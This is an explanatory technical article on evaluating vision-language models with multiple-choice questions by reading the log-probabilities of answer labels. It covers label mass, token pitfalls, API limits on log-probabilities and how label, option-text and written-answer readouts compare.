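# Scoring vision-language models on multiple-choice questions by the log-probabilities of answer labels

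## How a vision-language model answers a multiple-choice question

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers often test such models with multiple-choice questions. They give the model an image, a question about it and a short list of lettered options, and record which option it picks. The most common way to find the pick is to let the model write an answer and take the letter from that. Before the model writes each piece of text, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Testers can therefore skip the writing and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer should begin. They usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

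### The prompt

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. A complete one might look like this:

```
[image: a bowl holding three apples and one pear]
Question: Which fruit appears only once in the bowl?
A. apple
B. pear
C. plum
D. fig
Answer with the letter of the correct option only.
Answer:
```

The letters are the labels. The text of an option ("pear") is its content, which stays the same if the tester moves it to another label. The full stop after each letter is the delimiter, and the line break between options is the separator. An instruction and a cue, "Answer:", follow the options, and the cue marks where the answer should begin.

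Multiple-choice prompts have no standard format. *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets of questions about images. A-OKVQA puts its options on separate lines and labels them with lowercase letters in double brackets, while MMBench uses capitals with full stops and separates the options with semicolons. The cue for the answer also varies. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) ended its prompts with "Answer: (" because its labels ran from (A) to (F) and little except a letter was likely to follow the open bracket.

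### From image to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on these lists. A picture has no tokens, so a vision-language model needs extra parts that turn pixels into lists of the same kind.

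Most current models have three parts. An image encoder, already trained on many images, cuts the picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts each list to the size and form of the language model's embeddings. The language model then processes the converted patches in one sequence with the embedded question, "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). The converted patches are therefore called visual tokens.

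The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model. In most versions of Qwen3-VL, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The projector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. The language model is by far the largest part, with up to 235 billion parameters. The developers first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens.

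The usual visual encoders learn to match pictures with captions, and according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026) they discard texture and fine spatial detail in the process. A model can therefore answer wrongly because the necessary detail never reached the language model, and the label probabilities alone do not show which part failed. Some newer models drop the encoder and feed projected patches straight into the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that, at small scales, these models need more computation than models with encoders to reach the same performance. They predict that the gap closes within the compute budgets of current large models.

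With or without an encoder, the output comes from a language model and consists of text tokens. Methods for text-only models, and many of their problems, therefore carry over to models with image input.

### From tokens to probabilities

One run of the network over the whole sequence is a forward pass. At the end of it the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the vocabulary:

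$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over all tokens $u$. The resulting probabilities add up to 1 and make up the next-token distribution. To see the arithmetic, suppose that the vocabulary held only five tokens and that the fruit prompt produced these logits:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.10 | −2.29 |
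| B | 5.0 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.04 | −3.29 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.01 | −4.29 |
| The | 3.0 | 0.10 | −2.29 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. B leads A by 2 in both logits and log-probabilities, which makes B about 7.4 times as likely ($e^2$). All three columns rank the tokens in the same order. The total probability of the four labels, called the label mass, is 0.90. The remaining 0.10 is the probability that the answer starts with "The".

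To write text, the model picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs again. It can either always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much probability lands on the labels depends a good deal on how the developers trained the model. A base model has only been pretrained to continue text. After the fruit prompt, it may well continue with "B", as many exam papers do, but it may also continue with a second question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable replies, often followed by a stage that rewards the replies people prefer. Testers adapt the prompt to the type of model. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, gave base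 models an unfinished sentence such as "the correct answer is:" and instruction-tuned models a direct question. All 95 of their models were text-only.

Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is why Qwen3-VL comes in "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants. In a thinking variant, the first token after the prompt normally opens the reasoning, and the answer may follow hundreds of tokens later. First-token probabilities then do not measure the probability of the final answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a study of text models, states this limit for its own confidence scores.

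### Three readouts

A readout is the rule that turns a model's output into a choice or a score. In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) define a vision-language model's readout by how the tester builds the prompt, which tokens count as candidates, which answer each candidate stands for, and what happens in a tie. Specifying the readout matters because, in their tests with images, the same model could get quite different accuracies on the same questions under different readouts.

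For a **written answer**, the model generates text and a program extracts the choice from it. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used toolkit that first looks for an exact match with an option's label or content. If it finds none, it uses another language model to pick the option closest in meaning. The video benchmark *LEMON* (2026) has a similar two-step procedure. Fixed rules catch forms such as "(A)", "A:" or "the correct answer is D", GPT-4o interprets the remaining responses, and any that still fit no option count as wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues were stricter, telling the models to reply with only the letter and marking "A." wrong where the key had "A".

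**Label readout.** The tester runs the model once on the prompt, looks up the next-token probabilities of the labels at the point where the answer should begin, and takes the highest. For the fruit question that is B. The other tokens play no part in the choice, so B would win even if "The" had come out on top. In the notation of *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of text models, the prediction for a prompt $x$ is

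$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid x)$$

The rule tests both whether the model can work out that the answer is the pear and whether it can connect "pear" with the letter B. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the second ability multiple choice symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* and found that the text models of the time differed widely in it.

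In **option-text readout**, the tester scores the wording of each option, usually without listing the options in the prompt. The image benchmark *SEED-Bench* (2023) computed how likely each model was to generate the content of each choice after the question, and took the most likely choice as the model's answer. An option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. A plain sum penalises long options. Suppose "pear" is one token with probability 0.05, and "green apple" is two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The sums are −3.00 and −3.22, so "pear" scores higher, but the averages per token are −3.00 and −1.61, so "green apple" scores higher. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a text-only mathematics test, reports scores normalised for length for this reason. A common phrase can also score well just because it is common.

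### Why evaluators read the labels

Scoring by label probabilities began with text models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, ended every GPT-3 prompt with "Answer: " and took the most probable of the four letters as the prediction. GPT-3 was a base model, and *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that such models followed instructions too poorly for evaluators to interpret what they wrote. Evaluators could still compare the probabilities of the labels, so they could score every question.

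Some vision-language models have had the same trouble. Rosenthal and colleagues measured coverage, the share of written answers that consist of a valid label. With numerals as labels, coverage fell to zero in the worst cases for LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and Phi-3.5 (2024). In those cases, a tester could have learned nothing from the written answers about what the models could recognise in the pictures. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL (both 2025) reached 100% coverage in every format. Poor instruction-following is still a reason to score base, small or old models by log-probabilities, but it is a much weaker reason for recent instruction-tuned models.

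The label readout also needs no program to interpret text. Extraction rules have to be adjusted to the way each model writes its answers, and using a commercial model to interpret them costs money and makes results hard to reproduce. *SEED-Bench* avoided written answers partly because ChatGPT, which MMBench used to match answers to options, had achieved an alignment rate of only 87.0%. Extraction has improved since. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 responses from text models, which they first had to label by hand. It identified the intended option in more than 99% of test cases, but they warn that it may not suit models with very different styles.

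Scoring labels can also take less computation. According to Robinson and colleagues, a question with *n* options takes one forward pass with labels and *n* passes with option texts, or 2*n* if the tester also corrects for how common each text is. Generating a written answer takes roughly one pass per token, so scoring labels saves many passes if the answer would be a paragraph but none if it would be a single letter. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for detecting false statements about images. Its developers found that reading the probabilities was faster than generating and parsing text, and they used the time saved to run a larger model.

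Labels also let the model compare the options, because the prompt lists all of them. Robinson and colleagues tested this on 20 text datasets with Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, and the label readout beat the option-text readout on 16 of them. GPT-3, which was weak at symbol binding, did worse with labels. On a set of science questions, it scored 41.4% with labels and 57.4% with the best option-text variant, while Codex scored 83.0% and 65.6%, respectively. Bondielli and colleagues more recently found similar evidence for larger models. Accuracy rises steeply with model size when the options are in the prompt, but only slowly when the model has to rank separate statements by likelihood.

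The last advantage is that the result is graded. A written "B" looks the same whether B had a probability of 0.40 or 0.99. Wong and colleagues needed gradation because they were studying vague words. They showed people pictures of between 2 and 100 objects and asked them to rate on a sliding scale how accurate statements such as "There are many apples in the image" were. When they asked vision-language models to write a rating from 0 to 100, most replies fell at or near the ends of the scale. The label log-probabilities changed more gradually with the number of objects in three of the four models tested, although their correlations with the human ratings were modest, between 0.14 and 0.45. In the fourth model, InstructBLIP, they were almost unrelated to the human ratings. A label readout always returns finely graded numbers, but whether the gradation is meaningful has to be tested separately.

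The label readout is less common for vision-language models than for text models, as Rosenthal and colleagues note. VLMEvalKit relies on written answers for all of the more than 450 model configurations it supports. One obstacle is that token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. *MORABLES* (2025), a text benchmark built on fables, could obtain the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but nothing comparable from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5. A ranking that includes such models has to use their written answers. Evidence on label readouts with images therefore tends to come from models with downloadable weights, often small ones. The four that Zeng and colleagues tested range from 256 million to 3 billion parameters.

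## Extracting the label probabilities

A tester who has a model's weights can read its label probabilities with a few lines of code. Mistakes in that code rarely cause an error message, because it returns a number for every label even when the model was not about to write a label.

### The procedure

For an instruction-tuned vision-language model, the label readout takes eight steps.

1. Apply the chat template. Instruction-tuned models learned from conversations in which special markers showed where each turn began and ended. The template puts the same markers around the question and its options. A base model takes the plain text.
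2. Insert the image. The template has a placeholder for it, which the model's preprocessing code replaces with the visual tokens.
3. End the prompt where the label should come. With a chat template, this means adding the marker that opens the model's turn, and after it any cue that the label should follow directly.
4. Run one forward pass over the whole sequence, without generating text.
5. Read the logits at the last position. The network computes a set of logits at every position, each predicting the token after it, so only the last set concerns the answer. If the software pads short prompts to process several at once, the right position is that of the last real token.
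6. Pick out the label tokens by looking up the vocabulary entries for "A", "B", "C" and "D".
7. Take their log-probabilities.
8. Map the labels back to contents. If the tester reorders the options, "B" may stand for "pear" in one prompt and for "fig" in the next.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) followed essentially this procedure with text-only models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and repeated it for four orders of the options. They had mixed first-person comments into the pretraining text to give their models the values of a particular assistant character, and they used four-option questions to test whether the models' choices reflected those values.

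Step 7 can produce two different scores. The raw log-probability of a label $\ell$ after a prompt $x$ compares its logit with those of the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$\log p(\ell \mid x) = z_\ell - \log \sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}$$

The renormalised probability compares it only with the set of labels $L$:

$$q(\ell \mid x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in L} p(k \mid x)} = \frac{e^{z_\ell}}{\sum_{k \in L} e^{z_k}}$$

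The denominator in the middle expression is the label mass. Both scores give the same top label on any one prompt, because dividing every label's probability by the same number doesn't change their order. The expression on the right needs only the label logits, so a tester who uses it may never compute the label mass.

### Label mass

Suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.36, B 0.24, C 0.12 and D 0.08, and that all other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The label mass is 0.80, and dividing by it gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. A second item can produce the same renormalised scores with a label mass of only 0.05:

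| Next token | Probability, item 1 | Probability, item 2 | Renormalised, both items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.0225 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.0150 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.0075 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.0050 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.95 | – |
| Label mass | 0.80 | 0.05 | – |

With greedy decoding, the model would write "A" on the first item, since no token outside the labels can have a probability above 0.20. On the second, it would almost certainly start with something other than "A", because "A" could be the most likely token only if at least 43 other tokens split the 0.95 almost evenly.

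Someone who sees only the renormalised scores cannot tell these items apart. On the second item, the scores describe what the model would write in the rare case that it started with a letter. They may still rank the contents sensibly, but a wrong choice could come from an unsuitable prompt as easily as from poor recognition of the picture. The label mass shows which items need a closer look, but not whether the answer is right. A model can put 0.99 on the labels and choose the wrong one, or put 0.05 on them because it is about to write "The answer is A". A mean label mass of 0.80 can also mislead, since it may come from 0.80 on every item or from 1 on four fifths of them and 0 on the rest.

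Standard software gives little information about label mass. EleutherAI's *Metrics* documents the scoring rules of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. Its accuracy metric takes the option with the highest log-likelihood. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, first renormalises them over the options. None of the documented metrics reports label mass. However, one of them, "exact_match_mc", counts an answer as correct only if each of its tokens was the most likely in the whole vocabulary. When the options are single labels, the difference between ordinary accuracy and this metric is the share of questions on which the right label was the most likely label but some other token was more likely. Testers who keep the raw log-likelihoods can compute the mass themselves by converting them to probabilities and adding them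 up.

### Finding the right tokens

In most vocabularies, "A" and " A" (with a space before it) are different tokens. Which one is more probable depends on how the prompt ends. After "Answer:" the natural continuation has a space, while at the start of a new chat turn it usually has none. Suppose the 0.36 for A in the first item consists of 0.05 for "A" and 0.31 for " A", and the 0.24 for B consists of 0.10 for "B" and 0.14 for " B". Counting only the forms without a space puts B ahead by 0.10 to 0.05, although A leads when both forms are counted. Minder and colleagues counted both. The safe way to combine the two forms is to add their probabilities and then take the logarithm.

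The letter A is also an English word, so some of its probability may come from sentences such as "A pear appears only once". The label readout counts all of it toward option A.

Ending the prompt with an open bracket, as Wong and colleagues did, also makes the label without a leading space the natural next token. The bracket has to come after the marker that opens the model's turn. If it comes before, it is the last character of the user's message, and the model may start its turn with a new bracket. Some vocabularies have a single token for "(A". A prompt that ends in "(" then splits a string that was usually one token in training, which can shift the probabilities.

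Some labels take more than one token. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, asked models that process video and sound to rate the emotional arousal of speakers in the Canadian House of Commons. Human coders had used a scale from 0 to 10, but most of the models had no single token for "10". Their first token for it would have been "1", so the first token alone could not have distinguished a rating of 10 from a rating of 1. Licht therefore used a scale from 1 to 9 and converted the human ratings to match.

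The other solution is to score every token of the answer. In 2025, Donida Labati, Ferrara and colleagues, in *Investigating Vision-Language Models Biometric Capabilities via Sequence-Based Predictions*, did this for questions about photographs of faces. They gave three sizes of Gemma 3 an image and a question such as "How old is the person in this image?", appended each candidate answer in turn, and computed how likely the model was to produce it. The prompt did not list lettered options, so this is an option-text readout with very short texts. For an answer $y$ made up of tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$, the score is the average log-probability:

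$$S(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

The answer "42" consists of the tokens "4" and "2" and a final token that marks the end of the reply. Without the end token, the score for "4" would include cases where the model goes on to write "42" or "47". With it, the sum of the log-probabilities would give the exact log-probability that the model writes this answer and stops. Donida Labati and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities instead, to avoid favouring short answers, and then applied a softmax to the averages. The results add up to 1 over the candidates, but they are no longer the model's probabilities for the complete answers.

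The protocol produces the graded score that biometric tests require, without generating any text. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a system needs a score threshold, which can be adjusted to trade false matches against missed ones. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the rate was 8.28% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 4.00% for the largest. Age estimates were much worse, with the best of the three models off by 12.2 years on average, compared with 5.6 for a specialised system.

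Donida Labati and colleagues also report that written answers to multiple-choice questions underestimate the models. On the face pairs, the smallest model reached 91.7% with their method and 80.9% with written answers. But the prompts differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the readout. The 91.7% also depends on a threshold fitted to the test pairs, and the written answers had no such threshold.

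### Models that do not start with a label

The wrong chat template can lower the label mass or change the ranking. If the tester leaves the template out, or uses one from another model family, an instruction-tuned model receives a kind of input it did not see late in training. Testers may also leave it out deliberately. Minder and colleagues used the template for MMLU and their own questions, but not for ARC (science questions) or PIQA (everyday physics). They argue that the template puts a model into an assistant mode that can mask the effects of fine-tuning and make comparisons between models unfair. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable.

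Even with the right template, a model may begin its answer with prose instead of a label. Mai and Liang reported in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that Claude 3 answered in complete sentences even though the prompt contained five examples answered with single letters. They had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

Further training can also cause a model that used to answer with letters to begin with a sentence instead. Minder and colleagues continued training two of their models on chemistry text and measured the label mass on 60 questions before and after. It fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in the model pretrained with the persona comments, and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the one pretrained without them. Since it fell even without the persona comments, the chemistry training was responsible. After that training, the most likely first tokens were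 the openings of sentences.

To restore the readout, the researchers asked in ordinary language which of the four options was the best course of action, started the reply with "The best course of action is option", and read the label probabilities after it. Six other openings worked about equally well, raising the persona model's accuracy from 40.1% to between 55.3% and 56.6% (guessing would give 25%). With the original prompt, the low total probability on the labels had coincided with many wrong choices. A tester who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the chemistry training had damaged the model's values far more than it had.

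Licht checked the label mass of models with video input. The labels were the numbers on the rating scale. Instead of taking the most likely number, Licht computed an average weighted by the renormalised probabilities:

$$s = \sum_{n \in L} n \cdot q(n \mid x)$$

If the labels 3 and 4 each have a renormalised probability of 0.5, the rating is 3.5. This formula returns a rating no matter how small the label mass is.

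The checks used RAVDESS, a set of short videos in which actors speak a sentence with a given emotion. People had rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5. Qwen3-Omni Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni put nearly all the probability on the five numbers. The TowerVideo models put almost no probability on them when the prompt included rated examples, which usually make the answer format clearer. The smaller TowerVideo model's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the human averages without examples, but only 0.10 with five examples.

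Gemini 3 Flash Preview also often had a label mass well below 1, yet its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, close to the best models in the study. Low label mass is therefore a reason to examine the prompt and the model's most likely first tokens, but it does not by itself prove that the scores are useless.

Licht also let three of the models reason before giving a rating, and read the probabilities at the rating token. Almost all the label probability then fell on a single number, which removed most of the gradation that makes label probabilities attractive. This probably happened because the reasoning had already settled the rating and the last token only repeated it. With five examples, the correlation for Qwen3-Omni Thinking was 0.64 with reasoning and 0.72 without.

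Some variation remains even when every step is correct. Licht repeated the parliamentary ratings with three models after an upgrade of graphics cards and software, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.960 to 0.996. Differences this small matter little for averages, but they can reverse a choice between two nearly tied labels.

### Three scores for one model

A well-known dispute from 2023 shows how much the details can matter. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of text models, noticed that the MMLU score of LLaMA-65B was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to different programs for running the same benchmark. All of them placed five solved examples before each question, but they read the answers differently:

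| Program | Readout | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | Probabilities of the four labels | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| HELM (Stanford) | Written answer | 0.637 | 0.571 |
| LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 | Probability of each label followed by its option text | 0.488 | 0.527 |

The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B beating LLaMA-65B only in the harness. The prompts differed slightly too. The harness omitted the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", so the difference in readout may not explain the whole gap.

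In Hugging Face's example of the difference between the first two programs, the most likely next token was "Zygote". The original code ignored that token and gave the model a point because the correct letter was more likely than the other three. HELM would have marked "Zygote" as wrong. For LLaMA-65B, the two programs' scores were still within 0.001 of each other, which suggests that after five examples the model's most likely token was nearly always a letter. Contributors to the harness later changed its MMLU code to match the original, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable, even though they carry the same benchmark name.

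### Access through commercial interfaces

A tester can read every logit from a model with downloadable weights, but companies that sell access to a model decide what to return. Mai and Liang explain that HELM's 2024 MMLU leaderboard used written answers for all models because many recent interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not provide token probabilities.

According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Create chat completion*, a request may contain images and can ask for the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, although the reply sometimes contains fewer. These log-probabilities are for tokens the model generates, so the tester has the model generate at least one token and reads the list for the first.

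For reasoning models, the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot get label probabilities from them. Astra is the most capable model in the guide, so label scores are available only for weaker models in the family, and only when they answer without reasoning.

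APIs that allow requests for log-probabilities have not always returned them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off. All of them returned the log-probability of the token they had written. GPT-5.1 also returned lists of up to five tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when users requested two or more. A later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log-probabilities came back empty when the request also required a fixed reply format. Testers often use that feature to ensure that the model returns a valid label, so a short trial run is worthwhile before a large evaluation.

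*MORABLES* could not obtain a list of the most likely tokens and their probabilities from Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. By early 2026, Licht could obtain one covering the top 19 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Licht assigned a probability of zero to any rating not on the list. This works for a weighted average but not for log-probabilities, because zero has no logarithm.

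The probability of a label missing from the list cannot exceed that of the last listed token, or the probability left over after adding up the listed ones. With a list of 20, it is at most 1/21, or about 0.048. The tester can compute the scores once with the label's probability set to zero and once with it set to the upper limit, and see whether the choice changes. Forms of a label with and without a space take separate places on the list, so ten options with two forms each would fill a list of 20.

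If an interface returns no probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times with sampling switched on and counting the labels. OpenAI's interface allows up to 128 replies per request, although the available settings differ between models. A share of 0.45 among 128 replies has a standard error of about 0.04, so this method is much less precise than reading the label probabilities directly, and it needs far more computation. With a reasoning model, the shares instead measure how often different runs of reasoning end in each answer.

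## Comparing label scores with option-text scores and written answers

The same model often picks different options depending on whether its choice is taken from label scores, option-text scores or its written answer. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from text-only models.

### Scoring the wording of the options

The option-text readout adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The sum is the log-likelihood of option $a$, or $\mathrm{LL}(a)$. EleutherAI describes three corrections. The first divides the sum by the number of tokens and the second by the number of bytes (a plain English letter takes one byte). The third subtracts the unconditional log-likelihood, which is the score the same text gets after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", without the question. Researchers call the result pointwise mutual information,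 or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a) = \mathrm{LL}(a) - \log p(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The choice of rule can decide the winner. Suppose a model has to name the fruit in a picture and produces these values:

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Per token | Per byte | Unconditional | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pear | 1 | 4 | **−3.0** | −3.00 | −0.75 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| green apple | 2 | 11 | −4.4 | −2.20 | **−0.40** | −8.5 | 4.1 |
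| pomegranate | 4 | 11 | −5.2 | **−1.30** | −0.47 | −12.0 | **6.8** |

"Pear" has the highest sum, "green apple" the highest score per byte, and "pomegranate" the highest score per token and the highest PMI. The image and the question made "pomegranate" about 900 times more likely than it was without them, but "pear" only about 20 times more likely. PMI measures this increase, so a rare word can have the highest PMI.

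"Green apple" and "pomegranate" are equally long in bytes. "Pomegranate" has the better per-token score only because this vocabulary splits it into four pieces. EleutherAI's evaluation harness leaves out the per-token score because it depends on the vocabulary. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for testing base models, reply that the scores only have to rank the options within one model, where the vocabulary is fixed. The example shows that the split can change the ranking even within one model. Gu and colleagues also point out that scoring per byte or character gives "yes" an advantage over "no" because it has one more letter.

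No single rule for scoring option text is best on every dataset. Gu and colleagues compared several rules on 15 text-only base models. On OpenBookQA, a science test whose options often contain unusual phrases, average accuracy was 33.0% with the plain sum and 54.1% with PMI. On PIQA, PMI reduced average accuracy from 76.8% to 64.1%. They therefore fixed a rule for each dataset in advance, which also prevents testers from trying every rule and reporting the highest score.

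### Equivalent wordings

Apart from the effect of length, option-text scores can favor a wrong answer because different words for the same object split its probability. Suppose a photograph shows a bathtub and the options are "bathtub" and "shower". The model gives "bath" a probability of 0.40, "bathtub" 0.20 and "shower" 0.25. The two words for the right object total 0.60, but only "bathtub" is an option, so "shower" scores higher. Researchers call this surface form competition.

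PMI can help here. If "bathtub" has an unconditional probability of 0.02 and "shower" one of 0.05, the picture has made "bathtub" ten times more likely and "shower" only five times. Listing the options in the prompt can also help, because it shows the model which words to use and moves probability onto them. But Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that accuracy does not always rise with the total probability of the options. The added probability can go to wrong options too.

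Phrasing also affects comparisons between languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared English and Spanish text models with about a billion parameters, trained on the same knowledge. On the science test ARC-Easy, the English model led by 5.3 percentage points with summed log-probabilities, 5.9 per character, 8.0 per token and 4.4 with PMI. When the models wrote their answers, they did almost equally well. Most of the gap therefore came from how likely each model was to produce the options' wording. None of the usual corrections removed the gap.

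### Correcting for length without over-correcting

*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing an option's summed log-probability by its length often replaces a bias toward short answers with one toward long answers. This can happen when the first word of a phrase is hard to predict and the rest are easy. Suppose the first token of every option has a log-probability of −4 and every later token −1. A one-token option then has a sum of −4 and an average of −4, while a four-token option has a sum of −7 and an average of −1.75. The sum favours the short option and the average favours the long one, although the two differ only in length.

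Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, explicitly assumes how probable each answer length is, then computes the probability of each option given that assumption and the model's log-likelihoods. This removes linear length effects, in which the penalty grows by the same amount with every token. In the example, cancelling the penalty of 1 per token leaves both options tied at −3. The method needs no extra forward passes, and it showed less length bias than either the plain sum or the length-normalised score across the benchmarks tested. It does not address competition between equivalent wordings.

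Corrections can also lower accuracy on questions with images. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied PMI and length normalisation to vision-language models. Both raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter than the others and lowered it when the correct option was longer, so average accuracy rose only slightly or fell. This is surprising because both formulas favour long options when applied to a plain sum of token log-probabilities. The baseline may have been a score that already favoured long options, as can happen when models see the options in the prompt.

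### Labels against option texts

Changing from option texts to labels can matter more than any of these corrections. In 2024, Gu and colleagues collected published scores for Llama 3 8B, a text-only base model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2% with option texts and 25 solved examples in the prompt. Meta, the model's developer, reported 78.6% with labels and 25 examples, and OLMES obtained 79.3% with labels and five. The numbers and selection of examples differed, so these scores do not isolate the readout. Gu and colleagues also ran both readouts with the same five examples:

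| Text-only base model | ARC-Challenge, labels | ARC-Challenge, option texts | HellaSwag, labels | HellaSwag, option texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

With labels, the first two models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, although their option-text scores show that they could identify some of the correct answers. The Llama models did much better with labels on ARC-Challenge. On HellaSwag, option texts still scored higher than labels. The task there is to choose the most natural continuation of a passage, which is what a base model learns to produce.

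The two readouts require different abilities. To get a good label score, a model needs symbol binding as well as knowledge. To get a good option-text score, it only has to assign the right wording a higher probability than the wrong ones, without understanding the multiple-choice format. But because the model sees each option without the others, it cannot compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Borchmann (2025) argues that ARC-Challenge seemed much harder than ARC-Easy for modern models mainly because testers scored the options separately. When models could compare the options, the apparent gaps on several benchmarks shrank, and scores on OpenBookQA rose above human level.

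A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores the text of each one. The model can then compare the options without linking them to symbols. According to Gu and colleagues, scores in this format usually fall between those of the other two.

Models can learn the label format separately from the subject matter. Gu and colleagues found that the label score of a later version of OLMo-7B on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose past its option-text score. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) similarly reports that training very small text models to produce the correct label did not reliably improve their ranking of the option texts.

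More recent work supports choosing the readout by the model's size and stage of training. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested 26 text models with 2 billion parameters at many points in their training. They judged a test by whether its scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed only in format. Option texts won 76% of their comparisons and labels 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Because they tested so few large models, they treat the narrower gap as suggestive.

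These results are compatible with Llama 3's high label scores because Gu and colleagues measured the accuracy of finished models, while Qian and colleagues included models early in training, which may not yet have learned the label format. The criteria also measure how useful a score is for tracking progress, not whether it captures the right ability.

Showing the model the options also has a drawback, because it may choose among them without relying much on the question. *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) proposes a score based on how much the question changes each option's probability.

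### When the written answer differs

The label readout and the written answer can disagree even with the same prompt. If the first token under greedy decoding is a label, it is also the most likely label, so the two readouts agree as long as that letter is the reply's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) names two ways they can disagree, misalignment and misinterpretation. In misalignment, the reply starts with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, it starts with a label that is not the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

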